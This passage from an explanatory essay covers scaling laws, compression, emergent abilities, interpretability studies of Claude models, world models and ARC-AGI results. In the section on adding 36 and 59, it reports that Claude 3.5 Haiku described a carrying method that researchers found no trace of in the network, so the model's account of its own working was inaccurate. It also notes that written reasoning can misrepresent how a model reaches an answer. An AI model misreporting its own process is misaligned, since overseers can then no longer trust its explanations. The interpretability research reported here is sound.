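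A third explanation is about how crowded a network is. A transformer represents each token as a list of at most a few thousand numbers, yet it has to represent more than 50,000 different tokens and many abstract features as well. It can fit them all in only if their representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) shows that the overlaps add to the loss, and that this part of the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the length of the lists. In the paper's toy model, this holds for a wide range of feature frequencies, with or without a long tail. Four families of open models also fit the prediction. If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, its parameter count *N* grows as the cube of *m*, so this part of the loss shrinks as *N*^(−0.33). That is close to the Chinchilla law, in which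 the measured exponent is about −0.35.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, give further reason to doubt that the long tail alone explains power-law scaling. They generated a random graph with about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, and trained small transformers to predict a random walk along the links. No point was much more common than any other, so there was no long tail to learn. The loss still fell as a power law in both model size and the amount of training data.

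The most exact prediction so far is of how loss falls as training data grows. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that words far back in a text are only weakly related to the next one, so a network needs a lot of data to detect their influence. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, roughly as n^−β, and an estimate of it from P training tokens has random noise of about 1/√P. A network can therefore use about P^(1/2β) tokens of context. The avoidable uncertainty about the next token falls as n^−γ when *n* tokens of context are available, so the avoidable loss should fall as P^(−γ/2β). The researchers measured β and γ in a collection of simple stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents closely matched the results of training models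 on each, with nothing adjusted to fit. But γ can't be found by counting words, so they had to estimate it using trained models, which means the prediction wasn't entirely independent of the networks.

Several of these explanations could be right together, because a network can be short of data, weights or room in its lists. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, combine limited width with a long tail of word frequencies in a toy model, and get curves that closely match experiments on real text. But there is no single accepted theory, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the basic reason for the power law as unclear.

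### Prediction as compression

A system that predicts well can also compress well. Suppose two people have identical copies of a language model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. At each step, both copies produce the same probabilities for the next token. Using a method called arithmetic coding, the sender can encode a token with probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.001 takes about 10. The receiver uses the other copy of the model to turn the bits back into text.

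We can therefore calculate the length of the message from the loss, as Morris and colleagues did to measure memorisation. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, encoding a token takes about 2.8 bits on average, compared with nearly 16 bits to pick one from a vocabulary of 50,000 without a model.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) tried this with Chinchilla on images and sound. Chinchilla reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, while PNG, a format designed for images, reduced them to 58.5%. Chinchilla reduced recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could adapt to each file only through in-context learning. These figures don't include the size of Chinchilla itself, which takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The receiver would need a copy to decompress the files.

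Some people go further and hold that compression is intelligence. The best evidence comes from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), which compared language models' benchmark scores with the bits per character they needed to compress text. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was almost linear. The correlation was −0.88 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, −0.95 on the general knowledge test TriviaQA, and −0.89 on the exam questions in MMLU. On each coding test it was between −0.9 and −1.

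The paper calls this a universal principle, but a correlation across language models can't establish that. More training and better data can improve both compression and test scores, so the two would rise together even if neither were intelligence. The paper also measures intelligence by average benchmark scores, a technical sense of the word that people often put in quotation marks. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects that earlier work treated code as another natural language, although code has strict rules and no ambiguity.

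The relationship between loss and ability also depends on the mixture of training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models trained on the same mixture have similar abilities once they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and architectures differ. Even with the same mixture, a lower loss doesn't always mean a better score on a particular task. Amodei described one way this could happen. Whether a program works may depend on a few rare tokens, while most of the loss comes from the appearance of the text. He told Patel that he didn't expect this to stop progress, but that it would be his explanation if larger models stopped getting better.

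*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that even ordinary file compression depends on finding some structure, so the useful question is what the compression allows someone to predict. The paper is answering a version, about understanding, of the common objection that the program that makes .zip files compresses text and nobody thinks it is intelligent. It contrasts the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer, whose shorthand shortens text by exploiting regularities in how people write but won't help anyone predict where Mars will be next month. The paper concludes that compression alone "underdetermines what is understood".

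That is a good answer for understanding, but it gives up the claim that understanding is only compression. Someone could still claim that intelligence is only compression, and say that a .zip program is slightly intelligent and a better compressor is more so. But Legg and Hutter's definition requires success at goals, and no improvement in compressing files would give the program a goal or make it act on its predictions. A good predictor would be very useful to an agent trying to achieve goals in many environments, but it is not by itself such an agent.

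### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Even with a complete theory of loss, we might not be able to predict when a model will learn to add. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argue that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. Three-digit addition became a standard example. In the GPT-3 series, models with 6, 13 and 175 billion weights got about 1%, 8% and 80% of the sums right.

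In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that these jumps are a mirage, which researchers create by their choice of scoring method. CSET explains the argument. Many tests give a mark only if the whole answer is correct. Suppose that an answer is five tokens long, and that a model has the same independent chance of getting each token right:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right |
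|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 |

If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily with scale, the score for whole answers will stay close to zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply. Schaeffer's group rescored the addition problems by counting how many tokens someone would have to change to correct each answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly.

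This work falls short of debunking emergent abilities, though the House Science Committee wrote that it had. Wei's group had already warned that all-or-nothing scores can hide gradual improvement. Those scores are often the ones that matter, because a model that can almost do a task may be little more useful than one that can't do it at all. Schaeffer's group also found their smooth measures after the jumps had happened. Giving credit for each correct digit is an obvious smooth measure for addition, but CSET points out that it would be much harder to find one for how much a future model could help someone plan a biological attack.

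Most of this evidence came from a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with the same design and data but hundreds of different random starting points, called seeds. One task was to add numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. The share of successful networks grew gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network at each size could see either a sudden jump or a steady climb in accuracy, depending on the seeds.

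The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. They then made 80 copies of a half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open language model. They reset some of the final weights in each copy at random and trained the copies further on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25%, which is what guessing would give. All the copies of a model three times the size learned the format.

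Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that chance also affects when an ability appears during training. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds per size. Some of the smaller models never learned one of the tasks, continuing a repeated sequence. All the models of the two largest sizes learned it, and they tended to do so earlier. Even among these larger models, the timing varied from seed to seed.

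In the Pythia models, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version and the next. The jump coincided with a change in the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. When researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the version from just before it, they recovered most of the new ability. According to Amodei, addition develops differently, with the probability of the right token climbing long before a model gets a sum right.

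Schaeffer's group was therefore right about some jumps, but others are real changes in an individual network, even though the chance of one rises gradually with size. The experiments with many seeds used small models, because nobody can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times. Their results also count against part of the quanta theory. If two networks with the same design and data can learn different skills, or learn them at different times, then networks don't all learn skills in one fixed order of usefulness. Usefulness may still determine which skills they tend to learn first.

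### What the growth of abilities says about intelligence

Theories of loss explain an average over an enormous number of tokens, and most of them don't cover particular abilities. The quanta theory is an exception. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast an ability if they could estimate how often it would help to predict the training text. Such an estimate might be possible for adding three-digit numbers, but it is hard to see how anyone would make one for finding a proof in topology. A model may also learn much of that skill through reinforcement learning, where the frequency of patterns in text no longer determines what it learns. Researchers have good partial explanations of why the loss falls, and in a few small models they can say what changed when an ability appeared. For most abilities of a frontier system, nobody can yet explain why they appeared when they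 did.

A smooth fall in loss is not a sign of intelligence. The calculation with skills works equally well for a table of stored answers. If question *k* comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and the table holds the answers to the *n* most common questions, then the share of questions it can't answer falls as n^−a. This is the same law, but a table of any size would be no more intelligent than Block's machine. Barkeshli and colleagues studied a real example, random walks. Predicting them amounts to learning a table of probabilities, and power laws fitted the results about as well as they fit language. Smooth improvement isn't evidence against intelligence either, because someone who judges a finished system by what it can do has no reason to care whether its scores rose steadily.

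Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, try to connect growth and intelligence by definition. They say "emergent intelligence" exists only if a model's performance would approach a limit as its data, weights and training steps all grew without end, so an emergent capability doesn't have to amount to emergent intelligence. They conclude that models built like GPT-2 have emergent intelligence and models built like GPT-1 don't. But the limit could be low, and none of the main definitions of intelligence requires one.

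Sudden improvement may sometimes be evidence of intelligence, like the moment when a person understands something. For example, a network may stop guessing at sums and start using a method that works for any numbers. But the Qwen models improved just as abruptly when they learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format. The two kinds of improvement can look the same on a graph of scores, so researchers have to find out what changed inside the network to tell them apart.

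## What goes on inside a trained network when it gets things right?

A language model can complete "36 + 59 =" with "95" in several ways. It might recall the sum from its training text. On a multiple-choice test, it might rely on a shallow cue, such as where the right option usually appears. It might combine rules of thumb that each narrow down the answer a little, or use a general method that works for any two numbers.

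The difference matters directly to anyone who thinks intelligence requires the right kind of process. It also matters to people who judge only by results, because it affects which new problems the model will get right. For example, a stored answer to 36 + 59 doesn't help the model with 37 + 59.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how well that ability shows in a particular test. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". A model that has learned to find the subject will choose "are", while one that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will choose "is". The nearest-noun rule still gives the right answer for most short sentences, so high scores on those would show good performance but not this competence. Poor performance can also mislead. Some of the small Qwen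 models scored close to zero on multiple-choice questions because they never learned the answer format, so those scores are weak evidence of whether they could recognise the right answers.

Every way of reaching "95" lowers the loss on that token, so we can't infer from the training goal which one a network uses. People who commit the redescription fallacy skip this question when they conclude from the training goal that a model can't reason.

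### Reading a network and changing it

As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers can train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from these numbers whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such unused information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

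Researchers have to change the information to find out whether the network uses it. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment that erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations. The model then got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, show how far reading and changing can come apart. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found a pattern of activity that tends to make the model say that word at some later point. They calculated

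J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

where h is a token's activations at a middle layer and h_final is the activations at the last layer, for that token or a later one. J describes how a small change in the middle of the network carries through to the end, on average over a thousand sample texts. They could then list the words that a given set of activations inclines the model to say, or take out one word's pattern and put in another's.

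They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In fluent Spanish | In fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

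Across eight passages, the name of the passage's language appeared in the activations about equally often in all four tasks. The model must use some other information about the language to continue a Spanish passage, but someone who had only read the activations would have thought it used this pattern every time.

### Steps on the way to an answer

A model that has stored the answer to a two-step question does not need to compute the intermediate step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a step when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Most units in a network respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate Haiku using 30 million units called features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept.

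The features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers then tested this in Haiku itself by suppressing the Texas features and activating the ones for California, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut to the answer alongside the two steps, so recall and something like reasoning can both contribute to one word.

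One example shows only that this can happen. Gurnee and colleagues later tried 50 two-step prompts, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across all the prompts, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

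Swapping the intermediate concept, here the animal, took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the number. If the pattern for "spider" simply had some "8" mixed into it, both swaps should work at the same depth. It is less clear what happened in the trials that failed. The model may have used a shortcut, or the researchers' patterns may have missed part of how it represents the concept.

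Lindsey and colleagues also studied rhyming couplets and found evidence that Haiku plans a rhyme before it starts the second line. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line, ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the next line with the injected word 70% of the time. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar planning circuits in other language models.

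Haiku writes one token at a time, but here a word it hadn't reached yet affected the words before it. This is planning within a single line of verse, and we can't infer from it how a model plans a week of programming. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of such planning in only about half the poems they examined. They say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are ones where it worked.

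### Two ways to add 36 and 59

The same researchers traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing anything down. Two processes run at the same time:

1. One estimates the size of the answer. It treats the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60, and concludes that the total is near 92.
2. The other finds the last digit. It registers that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the total ends in 5.

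Of all the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

Haiku's explanation of how it got the answer was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found no sign of this in the network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations, but had to learn to do them internally without such guidance. Longer written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to how a model gets its answer either. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models sometimes do better after training on written steps that are invalid or make no sense.

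Haiku's procedure is more than a list of answers, but it isn't the school method. It gives the right total whenever the estimate is less than 5 away. Estimating that closely is fairly easy when the total is about 100, but for two six-digit numbers, whose total may exceed a million, it is nearly as hard as doing the sum. The school method of carrying avoids this problem because each step involves only one column, however long the numbers are.

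Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied arithmetic in four open models, including two from the Llama 3 family. To find which units mattered, they ran a model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, and replaced the activity of one part with its activity on a different problem. If the answer changed a lot, that part was important. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, about 200 units in each middle and later layer, or 1.5% of the units in that layer, were enough to produce the right answers.

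Most of these units followed simple rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180. Others were active when, for example, the first number was even. Each made the answers that fitted its rule slightly more likely, and together they favoured 158. The researchers matched 91% of the most important units to such rules. When they switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the problems the rule covered, and by less on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a stored table or a proper algorithm.

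The mechanisms have a lot in common with Haiku's, although this verdict sounds much worse. A rule about the range of the result plays much the same role as Haiku's estimate. Nikankin and colleagues also chose problems in which the model reads each number as a single token, which makes it hard to work column by column. They warn that models that receive the digits separately might work differently.

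### Parts that work in more than one place

A network that uses the same part for the same job in very different settings has something more general than a rule for one kind of question. For example, Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations and in a citation to volume 36 of a journal called *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku changed the year to 1998.

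The sharing of features between languages seems to increase with scale. When researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features to find the answer in all three, then others to put it into the right language. Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does.

Gurnee and colleagues tested how widely models can use a single concept. They replaced a model's internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and the same swap changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to fit. They then tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swaps produced the appropriate new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Models may handle small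 numbers in a more specialised way, as the arithmetic studies suggest, or these patterns may not capture how models represent them.

The researchers also removed the ten most active patterns at each token across a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 could classify the mood of a text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But under the strongest version of the removal, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and it became worse at completing analogies than an intact Haiku 4.5. So tasks within the same network differ greatly in how much they depend on these widely shared patterns.

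Gurnee and colleagues compare the patterns to the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe makes information available to many processes in the brain at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities with the human workspace. The finding that the model uses information flexibly doesn't depend on whether it has experiences.

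Analogy would be an especially useful ability to find inside a network, because it means recognising the same relations in an unfamiliar subject. In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B to name both the subject of a text and the general pattern it described. One text was about an ecosystem that collapses once stress passes a critical point. When Nordfors silenced the units associated with tipping points, about 4% of the total, the model named the wrong pattern, the Dunning-Kruger effect, but still identified the subject as ecology. When Nordfors silenced the ecology units instead, the model described a critical threshold but gave the subject as biophysics.

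The same tipping-point units mattered for texts on politics and cell biology, and silencing the same number of random units didn't have the same effect. Nordfors suggests that this separation of patterns from subjects is the mechanism of a language model's intelligence. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, which is a selection of demonstrations in one model. They rely on a map of the model's units that Nordfors made by an undisclosed method. Naming a pattern in a text is also easier than using an analogy to solve a problem.

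### Does the network have a model of the world?

Millière and Buckner define a world model, in a fairly minimal sense, as a representation that preserves the structure of a system's environment and that the system relies on to succeed. Their main example is a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could still use simple probes to read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When they altered the activations to flip a piece in this internal representation of the board, the network changed its next move to one that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using the representation to choose its moves.

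Researchers later found, however, that the network seemed to work out the positions on this board with many separate, local rules, some of which conflicted. There is also no evidence that it used the board to try out moves in advance.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reasoned that a network that has understood how a domain works should need only a few examples to learn new tasks that depend on the same structure. Their simplest domain was a line of up to five positions, with an agent that starts at position 1 and moves left, moves right or stays put. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers gave each position a random label, trained the network further on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different routes that ended in the same place.

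Before this test, a transformer's top choice of next move on the five-position line was legal every time. But it scored only 0.48 for treating routes to the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games was no better at treating identical boards alike than one without that training, and it was worse at telling different boards apart.

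When the researchers trained networks to draw the Othello board, the drawings often had mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. A network can predict a legal next move without telling two such boards apart. The networks had learned enough about the board for their original task of predicting legal moves, but not the complete board.

Their best-known test used planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

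F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. For one sample of solar systems they got F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all wrong. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

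The network hadn't learned Newtonian mechanics, but that alone doesn't show it was unintelligent. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits very well decades before Newton explained them, and nobody considers him unintelligent for not knowing Newton's laws. The network compares worse with Kepler in how general its rules were, because he used the same few for every planet, while the network behaved as if a different law held in each sample.

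The network was also fairly small and trained only on coordinates, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a frontier model whose training data included physics textbooks. But it does show that a network can make nearly perfect predictions, even on new cases, without learning the underlying law. Vafa and colleagues mention another network that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, after researchers built Newton's laws of motion into its design. Sutton advised researchers to leave out this kind of built-in knowledge.

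### Would people pass the same tests?

A strict standard for reasoning would require rules that work the same way whatever the subject. People often fall short of this. They accept bad arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion. An example is "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. People also find one well-known logic puzzle much easier when it is about catching underage drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner report that language models show the same effects, and that models tend to be less confident on the problems that people take longer to solve.

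People and models may have a general rule and still make mistakes like these because other knowledge interferes with it. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that some language models have a general circuit for such arguments, which conflicting knowledge can override. Mistakes with this cause would be failures of performance rather than competence.

People also know single-digit sums by heart, estimate, and misdescribe how they reached a decision. But someone who has learned to carry can take a pencil and add numbers of any length. Models can also write out their working. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the shared patterns harmed Sonnet 4.5's answers to maths word problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. It is therefore fairer to compare a person with a pencil to a model that can write out its working than to a single pass through the network.

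### Telling a general method from a store of special ones

A commenter on Leiter Reports argues that we should ask which algorithms and world models we can attribute to models on the basis of interventions, and that asking whether models interpolate or extrapolate is no longer very useful. A network with a general method should respond differently to interventions than one with a large store of special rules.

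| What researchers do | Expected with a general method | Expected with special rules |
|---|---|---|
| Change an intermediate step | The answer changes to fit, across many kinds of question | It changes to fit only for some kinds |
| Silence one part | Problems of every kind that need the method suffer | Mainly the problems covered by one rule suffer |
| Make the problem longer | Accuracy falls gradually, as there are more steps to get wrong | Accuracy collapses beyond a certain size |
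| Use strange content | Little changes, unless other knowledge interferes | Accuracy drops sharply |
| Teach a new task with the same structure | The network learns it from a few examples | Earlier training helps little |

No single test is decisive. People would do badly with strange content, and the network that predicted orbits might have learned a general method for orbits that didn't help with forces. Several results in the same column would be much stronger evidence than one.

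Millière and Buckner's clearest example of a general method is a small transformer that learned to follow variables through simple programs. If *a* equals *b* and *b* equals 7 in a program, the network has to work out that *a* is 7. Early in training it relied on shallow rules. Later it developed a mechanism that passed values along the chain, whatever the variables and values were. Researchers confirmed this by intervening on the mechanism.

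Language models are more mixed. Changing "France" to "China" redirects many kinds of answer, while silencing an arithmetic rule mostly harms performance on the problems it covers. There is also no sharp line between the two columns, since special rules gradually become a general method as they share more of their parts. In Choi's terms, what matters is how much more a network can do without a longer description.

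These methods work best on short and simple tasks. According to Anthropic, researchers in 2025 needed a few hours to understand what happened inside a model on a prompt of only tens of words. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 are far longer, and a trace as detailed as the one for 36 + 59 would be correspondingly harder to produce. The way Haiku adds doesn't show whether the models found those proofs by a general method of reasoning.

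## Does needing so much data and compute count against intelligence?

A network might use entirely general methods and still have needed an enormous amount of text to learn them. A common comparison is between the 10 trillion or so tokens used to train a language model and the 100 million words a child has heard by adolescence. The model needed about 100,000 times as much language, so its sample efficiency, meaning how much it learns from a given amount of experience, looks terrible.

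### Ten trillion tokens and a hundred million words

Both figures are about right. Amodei told Patel only that pretraining uses trillions of tokens, but the 8-billion-weight model that Morris and colleagues mention learned from 15 trillion. For the child, 100 million words by the age of 13 is about 21,000 a day, or two hours and twenty minutes of speech at 150 words a minute. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters, uses the same figure as its upper limit. A talkative family or a love of reading might double or triple the child's total, which makes little difference to a factor of 100,000. Tokens are shorter than words on average, so 10 trillion tokens is nearer 7.5 trillion English words, which would take about 95,000 years to read aloud without a break.

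The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how well ordinary pretraining could do with as much language as a child gets. With 100 million tokens, even a network of unlimited size would have a loss of about 4.3, compared with 1.85 for 10 trillion. A loss of 4.3 is equivalent to choosing among about 70 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.85 to choosing among about six. Nobody fitted the formula to datasets this small, however, and it describes a single pass through the text. A network that went over the text many times could do much better.

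The comparison counts only language, though, and children also see, touch and move things. If each eye sends the brain very roughly 10 million bits a second, a 13-year-old has taken in around 4 × 10¹⁵ bits by sight. A model trained on ten trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, has taken in 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this count the child has had 25 times as much data. But most of what reaches the eye is nearly the same as it was a moment before, and children born blind learn to talk and reason without sight, so vision probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

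What each learner gained from its data also matters. A frontier model can answer questions about Korean tax law and protein chemistry, which no 13-year-old can do. Some of the 10 trillion tokens went toward breadth that no single person has. And the comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the child's brain long before the child heard a word.

### Why bought skill doesn't count

François Chollet made sample efficiency part of his definition of intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task shows little about intelligence by itself, because developers can produce as much skill as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but it could handle only a small fraction of the game's characters. Its skill mostly reflected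 how much practice its developers could pay for. If a person played that well, we would expect them to learn the other characters quickly.

For Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it already knew, what experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. He also gave a formula. Leaving out some averaging and weighting, each task that the system learns to do well enough adds

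GD / (P + E)

to its intelligence.

- GD is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of a good solution that the learner can't get from the simplest solution that fits the training cases.
- P is prior knowledge, the share of a good solution that the system has before it starts learning.
- E is experience, the amount of relevant information it receives while learning.

Suppose two people reach the same standard at a new card game, with the same generalization difficulty (GD = 0.8) and prior knowledge (P = 0.1). One learns quickly, with little experience (E = 0.3), and scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 2. The other needs much more practice (E = 3.9) and scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 3.9) = 0.2. They play equally well, but the quick learner's intelligence score on this task is ten times as high. If the training cases already cover everything that will come up, GD is 0 and so is the score, however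 well the system performs.

Chollet defined these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, so, like Legg and Hutter's score, they can't be calculated exactly. E also includes only information relevant to the task. Most of the 10 trillion tokens are irrelevant to a puzzle about coloured squares, so the factor of 100,000 can't be used directly in the formula.

### Puzzles with coloured squares

Chollet's paper came with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, designed to control these quantities without calculating them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed shape with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old ones shouldn't help much, and the few examples are the only experience anyone gets with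 the new one. To keep prior knowledge roughly equal, the rules use only ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

Scaled models did badly on the ARC tests for years. Then in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. Using 172 times as much compute raised its score by only about 12 points, to 87.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, publishes costs alongside scores, and its *Leaderboard* describes the relationship between cost per task and performance as a key measure of efficiency. Chollet's measure is somewhat different. His formula has no term for money or computing power, and a very cheap system could still have needed a huge amount of experience.

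ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people with no training could solve all of them, but the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24%, at $0.20 a puzzle. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware. Larger models had no such limit, and The Decoder reported in March 2026 that both versions were effectively saturated, largely because of software built around the models. The offline entries caught up within the year. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the results released in December, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

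*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model write candidate programs to transform the grids, test them on the examples, and revise them. The run takes 12 hours on four modest graphics chips, or 12 minutes of one chip's time for each of the 240 puzzles in the test.

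The language model's score doesn't account for its pretraining. Measuring how much a network can learn from the puzzles alone requires starting with random weights. Vakde did this in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, using a small transformer and about a thousand puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one chip, and the model scored 44% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on those of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. These results are much better than the comparison with children would suggest, but well short of those from systems that start from a pretrained model.

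A system can be cheap to run and need little data but still perform poorly. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system that uses no neural network and searches for short programs that fit the examples. It costs $0.000035 a puzzle, over 5,000 times less than the best 2025 entry, and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A ranking based only on points per dollar would put it far ahead of that entry.

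### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of games in which the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions. Nobody explains what the cells represent, what the actions do or how to win. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use to test models and 55 for the competition. Only the public games are available for general study, so developers can train on games similar to those in the official tests, but not on the exact ones.

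*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores an AI system on each level it completes by comparing the number of actions it took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. The score is (*h*/*a*)², up to 115%, so a system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Because of the squaring, a score close to zero can mean that a system finished very few levels or that it finished many of them slowly.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the early official scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores, and Faisal gives the December scores.

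| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | Not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

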